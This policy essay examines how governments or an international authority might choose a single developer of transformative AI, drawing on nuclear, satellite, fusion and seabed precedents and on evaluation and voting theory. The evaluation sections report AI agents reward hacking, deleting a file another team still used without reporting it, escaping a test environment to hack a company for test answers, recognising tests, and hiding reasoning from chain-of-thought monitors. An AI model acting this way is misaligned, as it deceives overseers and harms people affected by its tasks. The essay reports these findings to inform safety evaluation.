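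These safeguards have drawbacks. If one government could use a kill switch without the others' consent, it could block the entire project to get its way on something else. Dividing the weights protects a stored copy of the model better than a running one, because the weights have to be in usable form while the model runs.

The project would also train models three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise build. Forethought's author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead big enough that the project could pause for months at the most dangerous points. But the lead makes development safer only if the members use it to pause, and the treaty doesn't require them to. The treaty calls for a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for moving to more capable models, but leaves the policy's content to a later vote.

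The author considers the project feasible and desirable only tentatively, thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong, and does not plan to continue this line of research. The note is meant partly as preparation in case political opinion changes suddenly. The author thinks such a project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but that they will more probably see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet.

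### Who would pick Forethought's lab?

Intelsat for AGI would contract the research out to one or more companies, and Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The draft treaty classes the choice of lab as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes. The main text of the proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

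This omission could determine who chooses the developer. Votes are in proportion to equity, of which the United States gets 52% and the other eight founders get 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries that refrain from frontier training, whether or not they are members. The last 23% goes on sale in stages to later members, including companies, which get no votes. Since the project can't start without a lab, the members would probably have to choose one before selling much of that 23%. The American share of the vote would then depend on which equity counts:

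| Equity that counts in the vote | US share |
|---|---|
| All of it, including unsold shares | 52% |
| The founders' shares and the 10% reserve | 68% |
| The founders' shares only | 78% |

Forethought says the United States gets 52% of the votes, so the first row is probably the intended one. In that case, the United States would need the support of nearly all the other founders, whose combined 15% would bring the total to 67%, just enough to pass. Under either other reading, the United States could choose the lab alone. The second condition would prevent this, because the United States would always need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

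On any reading, the other countries cannot impose a lab that the United States opposes, because they never have more than 48% of the votes. A stalemate is therefore quite possible, with the United States backing one company and most of its partners another. Forethought does not specify what happens then. If the ban on training outside the project is already in force, all sides have a reason to compromise, but if it starts only once the project has a lab, the company that is ahead benefits from any delay in choosing one.

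Forethought also gives the members no criteria for choosing which company to vote for. It defines the safe, secure and beneficial AGI that the project should produce, but not how to judge which company is most likely to produce it. It proposes no shortlist, call for bids or independent assessment. The members could avoid the choice by hiring several companies, but those companies would then compete inside the project. They might cut back on safety for the same reasons as before, unless their contracts removed the reward for finishing first.

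### Bringing in China

All the projects above could leave the United States or its alliance racing against China. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the two countries to reach transformative AI at the same time, so that neither can dominate the other or has a reason to attack for fear of falling too far behind.

They reject disarmament like that in nuclear treaties because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, whereas one that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it might bring. But AI models, unlike missiles, cost almost nothing to copy, so either country could let the other catch up immediately by sharing its best model. This would require trust, because each could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

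Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, and suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name "OpenSeek". Both governments would channel their AI investment into the merged lab and help it recruit the best researchers from each country. It would produce one base model, which each country would adapt to its own values. Each country would also get about half of the computing power for running the model, since a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

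OpenSeek would not strictly be a designated developer, because Goldstein and Salib don't ask either country to ban its competitors. They expect it to stay ahead through talent and money. The plan depends on this, because if a national lab overtook OpenSeek, the original problem of trust would return. Both countries would have an incentive to let that happen, and each could easily do so by contributing its second-best lab and keeping the best one at home. A rule for choosing the labs would have to prevent this, perhaps by letting each country pick the other's contribution, but Goldstein and Salib offer no such rule. The United States would also give up more than it received, as long as Chinese models remain several months behind.

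A worldwide monopoly would close the gap that OpenSeek leaves. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development, permit narrow AI systems and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether states would agree to a moratorium or which rules would enforce it.

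Forethought compares an alliance of democracies with a global project led by the United Nations, and finds the alliance more feasible and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. The global project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China. Only an authority that includes every serious rival can end the whole race, but that kind of authority is also the hardest to create.

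### Merging, hiring or building

Whoever holds the authority has three basic options: merge the existing labs, hire one of them, or build a new one. Each gives today's leading companies different reasons to cooperate or resist.

A merger would give every lab a share instead of choosing one lab, but the labs would have to agree on the shares. Suppose three labs have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the race has a 25% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing is then worth 45, 22.5 and 7.5 to them. If a merger removed the danger entirely and divided the prize equally, each would get about 33, and the leader would rather race. If the shares matched their chances of winning, all three would gain, but each would also have a reason to race ahead or exaggerate its progress until the valuation. Under any fixed division that gave them at least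 45, 22.5 and 7.5, none would do worse than by racing, and they would have the remaining 25 to bargain over. Agreeing on a division early would reduce the incentive to look strong.

Even after a merger, someone has to decide whose research plan gets the compute and whose safety rules apply. Belfield's partnership would face these decisions when it absorbed the remaining projects, and so would OpenSeek, whose researchers would answer to two rival governments.

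Hiring one company is simpler and keeps a working team together. But in the same example, the two companies that lose the contract give up prospects worth 22.5 and 7.5, so the authority has to pay them or compel them to stop. Before the decision, each company would campaign for the criterion that suited it best. Once the losers had disbanded their teams, the authority couldn't easily replace the winner, which could then demand more money or resist a pause. Forethought's draft treaty reduces this risk by giving the project ownership of the models, so the members could move them to another contractor, though the new contractor would lack the first one's experience.

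If the developer is a new institution such as MAGIC, no company can win the role by racing for it. But every company would lose if the institution succeeded, so they all have a reason to finish building transformative AI before it opens. The institution would also start without a model or staff. Goldstein and Salib would offer researchers the highest pay and the most resources to join their proposed joint lab, and a new lab would probably have to do the same. Forethought's author expects that some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a government project, though an international one might appeal to them more. If the authority banned outside development before the new lab was ready, many researchers would need jobs, but nobody would be working at the frontier in the meantime, which an authority willing to wait might consider a benefit.

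## What happened when governments designated one developer before?

Governments have tried to put one organisation in charge of nuclear energy, communications satellites, a fusion reactor and deep-sea mining. The nuclear plan failed before it took effect. The satellite and fusion deals held, largely because the parties that lost out got something they wanted and didn't have to give up much. The seabed arrangement is in trouble because the United States never joined it and is now preparing to license mining on its own.

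### A single owner for dangerous nuclear work

In early 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed handing the technology to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) follows the plan from its drafting to its collapse. The consultants who wrote most of it, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspections alone could control national nuclear programmes. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so an inspector has to guess what its owner intends. But if only one international body may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. A worldwide ban on frontier training outside one AI project would have the same advantage.

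The committee's report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own all uranium mines and do all the dangerous work. Countries would give up their weapons programmes, and in return they could run power stations on the authority's fuel and do peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If it broke down and each host seized the plants on its soil, no country would have a large advantage.

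The plan also relied on the consultants' belief that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel, making it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. Other scientists attacked the idea as soon as the plan became public, and denaturing never worked. Forethought's exemption for large AI models that cannot automate AI research depends on a similar separation, and would fail if nobody could reliably identify those models.

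President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, partly because Congress trusted him. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch made the plan harsher because he wanted swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. He presented it in June 1946, and days later the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a different plan.

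| Dispute | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| Punishment of violators | International | Under each country's own law |

Each government proposed to make its own main concession last. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. A treaty on AI would have the same defect if it made other countries list their data centres before the leading country accepted any limits.

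Better drafting could hardly have solved the problem of inspection. To rule out a secret bomb programme, foreign inspectors would have needed access to much of the Soviet Union, which would have exposed the country's military weaknesses. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to Soviet leaders to threaten their country's survival.

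The veto got more attention than it deserved. Baruch didn't want the Soviet Union to be able to veto punishment for its own violations. Critics, including Acheson, replied that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. Baruch also left himself little room to compromise by telling Americans that removing the veto was essential.

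Zaidi and Dafoe call the American plan's failure overdetermined, because several causes were working against it. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep their bombs as protection against the larger Soviet army, and expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. Neither side paused its bomb programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

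Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only nuclear power, officially offered to give up its monopoly on certain conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe think a spectacular technology and a recent catastrophic war made this possible. They also suggest that a fair bargain would have been easier to find if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946, so they might find it easier to agree on the order of steps in a deal.

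### Comsat and Intelsat

When the US government designated a developer for satellite communications in 1962, it passed over AT&T, the company that was ahead. AT&T carried almost all international calls from the United States and had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the government objected. AT&T's design was closer to completion, but it needed expensive ground stations and would have served mostly rich countries. The government wanted to reach developing countries too, to compete with the Soviet Union for influence. It also disliked the prospect of an AT&T monopoly.

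Congress instead created a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). Communications carriers could buy half of its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. AT&T, the previous leader, gave up its own system but bought more than a quarter of Comsat, so it had a stake in the company that replaced it.

A worldwide system also required foreign ground stations and radio frequencies. In August 1964 the United States and its allies signed an interim agreement that founded Intelsat, a consortium managed by Comsat. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

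Each member's share determined both its costs and its votes. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. The European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them. Later members together could take at most 17%, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

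For important decisions, such as the type of satellite or a large contract, the United States needed partners with another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at least one European member had to agree. But if members failed to settle certain early decisions within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points. If those three countries sided with the United States, the Europeans could then only delay the first satellites.

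In exchange, the partners received satellite service, a return on their investment and free use of inventions made under Intelsat's contracts. Comsat put the engineering work out to tender, and when bids were equally good, it had to spread contracts among the members roughly in proportion to their shares. The partners were also promised permanent terms later. Everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then, which would put the Europeans in a stronger position.

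The United States kept that promise. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) capped any member's vote at 40% and ended Comsat's management contract after six years. It also ended the American veto. Major decisions could pass with either two-thirds of the votes, which the United States could still prevent, or the agreement of all but three of the governors on Intelsat's board, regardless of how many votes they held. To be sure of blocking a decision, the United States now needed three other governors to join it.

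By then Washington had much of what it wanted. Intelsat had adopted the type of satellite the government preferred and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, although the Soviet Union set up a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Under the 1973 terms, members who wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt. Regional systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of the business, and governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

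The two-stage bargain would be riskier with AI than it was with satellites. The proposed Intelsat for AGI copies it, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The United States gave up control in 1973 as its lead was shrinking, but after AGI its lead might be growing and it might no longer need its partners. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to give up control then.

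### A reactor site and a loser's package

ITER is an international project to show that a large fusion reactor can produce far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. By the end of 2003, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan were competing to host it. Russia and China supported the European Union's bid, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's. The six members needed a consensus, and the stalemate lasted 18 months.

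The European Union had already settled a similar contest among its own members. It chose Cadarache over a site in Spain, and gave Spain the headquarters of the European agency that would manage the EU's contribution. In late 2004 it told Japan that it was prepared to build at Cadarache with whichever partners would join.

In May 2005 Europe and Japan agreed on what the host would pay and what the losing candidate would receive, without saying which would be which. On June 28, in Moscow, the members chose Cadarache. The main terms were these:

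- Europe would pay half of the construction costs, and the other five members 10% each.
- Japan would get 20% of the staff positions and, through a transfer of European contracts, about 20% of the industrial work.
- Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general.
- Europe would pay half of a ¥92 billion programme of additional fusion research, with most of the facilities in Japan.

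Japan's share of the jobs and contracts was thus about twice its share of the costs. Settling the package first gives a candidate that might end up in either role a reason to make both acceptable. The uncertainty was only partial in this case, because by May many observers already expected Japan to give way. Even so, companies competing to develop AI could likewise agree on the losers' compensation before anyone applies the rule that picks the winner.

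The deal held, and a Japanese diplomat, Kaname Ikeda, became ITER's first director-general. A fusion machine that Europe helped build in Naka, Japan, first produced plasma in 2023. ITER is still under construction after long delays. Japan gave up only the chance to host the reactor. It remained a member with access to the results, and nobody asked it to stop its own fusion research. But a company that lost a contest to develop transformative AI would have to abandon its main line of work.

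### The seabed and the country outside the treaty

The International Seabed Authority allocates mineral rights in international waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It designates many developers, each for one area. A contractor gets the exclusive right to explore its area for 15 years, and rivals can apply for other areas.

The treaty also protects developing countries, which might otherwise find the best sites taken by the time they could afford to mine. It does this with the cake rule, in which one side divides and the other chooses. A company that applies for a new area of metal-rich nodules generally has to propose one big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The authority then chooses one half to reserve for developing countries, and the company explores the other. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has little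 to gain by misreporting their value.

The rule works only for applicants who recognise the authority. The United States rejected the treaty's mining provisions in 1982. Other countries rewrote those provisions in 1994, largely to meet American objections, but the Senate has never approved the treaty. Since 1980 the United States has had its own law for licensing companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under that law, and within days a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied.

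The firm's other subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority, but nobody could start commercial mining because the authority had not finished its rules. A chosen developer, not just a rejected one, may therefore defect if it gets tired of waiting and another government offers faster approval. An AI developer that objected to a long pause might do the same.

Both processes moved slowly in 2026. In June the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found a second firm's exploration application in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). In July the Seabed Authority's council again delayed its mining rules (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). Critics such as James (2026, *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race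 to Mine the Seabed*) object that the American route lets companies bypass UN protections.

NOAA certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on September 30, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' case). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

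The government's first deep-sea exploration leases, which it awarded on November 20, are a separate matter because they cover American federal waters, where the United States doesn't need the Seabed Authority's consent. One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

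In international waters, an American mining licence gives exclusive rights only against other Americans and companies from countries that agree to honour it. The treaty forbids its members to recognise mineral claims made outside it, so a company with an American licence could have trouble refining or selling its metals abroad. A country that built transformative AI in defiance of a treaty could use it at home without other countries' recognition.

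### What made the deals hold

| Case | Prize | Visibility of cheating | Compensation | Dominant state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Control of atomic weapons | Low without intrusive inspection | Peaceful nuclear energy | United States, with the only bombs | Never adopted |
| Intelsat | International satellite traffic | High, since launches are hard to hide | Shares, contracts, technology and later renegotiation | United States, inside the deal | Near-monopoly for over a decade |
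| ITER | Hosting a research reactor | High, but little reason to cheat | Extra jobs, contracts and research | None | Held |
| Seabed Authority | Minerals in assigned areas | High, since ships and licences are visible | Other areas, and reserved sites for developing countries | United States, outside the treaty | US licensing under way |

AI offers military power, the kind of prize that defeated the Baruch Plan, as well as wealth. Forethought argues that very large benefits could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth an enormous amount. This is plausible for money, since a country that already has more than it can spend has less reason to risk war for more. Military power is different, because a country with a small share of it may be at the mercy of whoever has the rest. Generous profit-sharing might therefore fail to satisfy a state that isn't chosen to develop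 AI, even if it would satisfy a company in that position.

The successful packages offered the losers more of what they were competing for. Japan wanted fusion jobs and facilities and got both. Intelsat's European members got satellite technology and a growing say in the system. The Baruch Plan, which failed, offered the Soviet Union reactor fuel when Stalin wanted a bomb. The closest equivalent for AI would be access to the chosen developer's models and some control over how it used them.

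Being able to detect cheating mattered less than the failure of nuclear inspection suggests. The American government is openly challenging the Seabed Authority by executive order, and the authority cannot make it stop. Detection deters cheating only if the other parties can do something about it. A seabed mine takes years to pay for itself, which gives buyers and courts time to respond, but with AI the other parties would have to act before the cheat finished building it.

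Countries can reach an agreement quickly when one of them is dominant. The United States set up Intelsat in two years, largely because the Europeans had no alternative, while ITER's more equal members spent almost as long deadlocked over the site alone. But the United States chose to share satellites because imposing a system on other countries would have been poor propaganda, and it has no comparable reason to defer to the Seabed Authority. In AI, Forethought expects allies to have more bargaining power than they did in 1964 because the United States depends on foreign chipmakers, and thinks this could slow negotiations.

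### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

The nuclear precedent influences AI policy far more than the others. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others, although people have paid too little attention to how nuclear command and safety and the Manhattan Project differ from their supposed counterparts in AI.

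In the 1940s governments owned and paid for nuclear development, but an authority that designates an AI developer will have to deal with private companies that already have customers and investors. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI is already part of the ordinary economy, so controlling its supply chain would disrupt far more businesses than controlling uranium did. Negotiations over the atomic bomb also began after people had seen what it does to a city, while many of the dangers of AI remain theoretical.

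AI also differs from nuclear weapons in strategic value. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so rivals have a natural point to stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. A treaty that left two countries with equal AI systems might therefore be less stable than nuclear deterrence, since either could still gain by moving ahead.

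Gibbons finds the comparison most useful as a warning about power held by one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Unlike a bomb, which does its damage when its owner uses it, a released model would do much of its harm later, through other people's use. Baruch's authority would have kept dangerous material locked away, while a designated AI developer would face pressure to distribute its products as widely as possible. If the licence governed only training, the developer's chief executive would decide what to release, with no rivals to offer an alternative. Some nuclear-armed states require more than one person to approve a launch, and an authority could write a similar rule for releases into the developer's licence.

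## Could evaluators or voters pick the developer?

Evaluators can already tell careful AI systems from careless ones in some respects, but they can't reliably say which of several good developers is the safest, so their evidence is better suited to excluding candidates than to choosing one. Voters could choose, but any rule that gives them a real choice among three or more candidates either sometimes rewards them for lying about their preferences or leaves a lot to chance. The candidates know the most about each other's work but also have the strongest reasons to lie.

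### What evaluators can measure

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, is close to a public ranking of AI safety. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

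Gray Swan tested 20 models. These are some of the results, including several from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
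| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is much less secure. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. If Gray Swan added a scenario in which Astra always cheated and Fable never did, Astra's rate would rise to 4.6% and Fable's would fall to 3.9%, reversing their order.

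Google's three models also show how hard it is to give a company a single score. An authority would have to decide whether to judge Google by its best, worst or most recent model.

Gray Swan's results favour OpenAI, but another set of tests would have favoured Anthropic in a choice among four models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for banned shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. These were older models on different tasks, and the gap between 9.1% and 11.4% could easily be chance.

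Both sets of figures also depend on how much of the cheating was detected. The US standards agency NIST warns that its counts show only what its current detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

### Inside one company

Public tests can't show how a company trains its unreleased models or how fast it is progressing. Evaluators need inside access to learn that, and in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got an unusual amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, and its staff saw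 internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The benchmark data alone gave an estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

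Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

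A losing candidate would find that hard to accept. If an authority let Anthropic's rivals see the redacted evidence, they would learn the secrets the redactions protect. Otherwise, they would have to give up their main business because of a report they couldn't read.

The assessment also covered only one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions. An evaluator that depends on companies' cooperation can hardly rank them. An authority that wanted a ranking would have to give evaluators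 a legal right to enter every company and publish what they found.

Evaluators' access was already improving by the end of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and set out a standard of independence under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

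### What happens when the ranking decides the winner

Companies have some reason to do well on safety tests today, because customers and regulators read the results. If the top scorer won the sole right to develop transformative AI, companies would have far more reason to do well, and they could raise their scores without becoming any safer.

A company could train its models on tasks that resemble the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, but a determined company could guess at them from the published descriptions. A company could also enter an unusually timid model, or one built only for the test. Companies may already differ in how closely they tune their models to benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the recent speed-up dropped from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that one explanation METR considered was that Anthropic's models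 are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Some forms of gaming would make the models more dangerous. Evaluators often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of bad intentions. A company that penalised suspicious reasoning during training might get a model that reasoned the same way without writing it down. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic about this kind of training pressure. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible, but looked more closely when METR asked for details and found that it might not have been. Anthropic corrected its answer when little depended on it, but a company competing for a monopoly would have a strong reason not to look again.

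Models can also cheat on the test without their developer's help. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that such cheating can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. A ranking based on ability would give that model a higher score and might place it above a rival that didn't cheat.

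### Testing a system that doesn't exist yet

Even an honest ranking would be based on tests of the models that companies have now, but the authority wants to know who would be safest with a much more capable one. METR's estimate implies that in the past year Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. If so, test results go out of date about twice as fast as they used to.

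More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. In its 2025 review, METR warned that Claude Opus 4 might have learned to tell when it was being tested without mentioning this in its reasoning, so good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR worried less about this because Opus 4 had limited abilities, but a transformative system would not have the same limits. Developers know that their methods are incomplete, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits each fall short.

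The developer may also change after it wins. A developer that took great care in order to win would have less reason to be careful once it had no rivals. Or it might become more careful, since nobody would be close behind it. Tests during the contest can't show which is more likely. An authority could repeat the tests at each stage of development and stop the developer if it failed, but stopping it would be a difficult decision once every other team had disbanded.

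### Why a pass mark is sturdier

With a pass mark, evaluators decide only whether each candidate is safe enough to be considered. Suppose that four developers would have a 4%, 5%, 6% and 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that evaluators' estimates can be off by up to 3 percentage points. If evaluators ranked the developers, any of the three safest could come first, but a pass mark set at a maximum risk of 15% would always admit those three and exclude the fourth. Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe this precisely, but the same reasoning applies to cruder measures.

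Developers also have less to gain by cheating under the pass mark. In a ranking, the developer with a 6% risk could win by hiding two or three percentage points of it. Under the pass mark, it would qualify without hiding anything, while the reckless developer would have to hide at least seven points even if the evaluators' error favoured it as much as possible.

Evaluators already make judgements of this kind. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR didn't need to compare the report with OpenAI's to reach this finding.

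Candidates close to the threshold would still dispute whether they had met it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculation, one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two honest readers of the same evidence can disagree about whether a threshold has been met. An authority should therefore settle in advance who makes the final decision, and should probably fail candidates whose results are unclear.

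A pass mark has other drawbacks. Once a developer is sure to pass, the contest gives it no reason to become safer. And if several developers pass, someone has to choose among them.

### Why voters have reasons to lie

Voters could choose the developer, but a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s limits what any voting rule can do. If at least three candidates can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance, then either one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or some voter can sometimes do better by lying about their preferences.

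In the lunch example from the beginning, a run-off stopped curry from winning against the wishes of five of the nine colleagues. But suppose the four curry lovers prefer sushi to pizza. If two of them vote for sushi in the first round, curry drops out and sushi beats pizza by six to three, so they avoid the pizza they would have got by voting honestly. A cleverer rule might prevent this trick, but the theorem shows that it would still be open to other tricks.

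With only two candidates, a simple majority vote is strategy-proof. Narrowing the field to two would just move the fight to the shortlist, though.

Questions with answers on a scale, such as how strict the pass mark should be, are also an exception. Suppose five states each name the highest risk they would accept, and the authority uses the middle answer. If they name 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the mark is 5%. The state that wants 20% can't raise the mark by naming 50%, because the middle answer would still be 5%. No state gains by exaggerating, provided that each prefers marks closer to its own ideal.

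This condition could easily fail once the candidates' scores are known. Suppose a state's company has a risk of 6% and a rival has a risk of 4%. The state would be happy with a mark of 7%, which admits both, and might also accept 3%, which excludes both. It would most dislike 5%, which admits only the rival. States should therefore vote on the mark before anyone runs the tests.

### Letting a random voter decide

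In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that involve chance. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and never picks a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate. With three or more candidates, such a rule is equivalent to drawing one voter at random, with chances that don't depend on the votes, and letting that voter's favourite win. Economists call this random dictatorship, and it is the lunch rule in which the colleagues draw a slip from a hat.

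Voters do best by voting honestly under this rule because a ballot counts only if its voter is drawn, and then it alone decides the winner. But if one state in ten backs a reckless developer, that developer has a 10% chance of winning. The authority could reduce this risk by letting voters name only candidates that had passed the evaluators' test.

A less obvious drawback of random dictatorship is that it never picks a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose three states each value a win for their own company at 100, a joint international project at 90 and a win for a rival company at 0. Random dictatorship gives each company a one-in-three chance, so each state's expected value is only about 33. The joint project has no chance of being picked, even though all three states would be much better off with it.

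If every state with a candidate names its own, the vote also provides no information about which developer is safest, and the choice is in effect a lottery among the states.

### When the candidates are the voters

Developers probably know more than anyone else about which of their rivals are careful. Economists call it impartial selection when the members of a group vote to choose one of themselves, under a rule that prevents anyone's vote from affecting their own chance of winning. A candidate that cares only about winning then has no reason to lie.

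Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin proved a limit on impartial rules, which *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019) restates. If each candidate names one other and the rule uses no randomness, any impartial rule that always chooses a candidate named by all the others will sometimes choose a candidate named by nobody.

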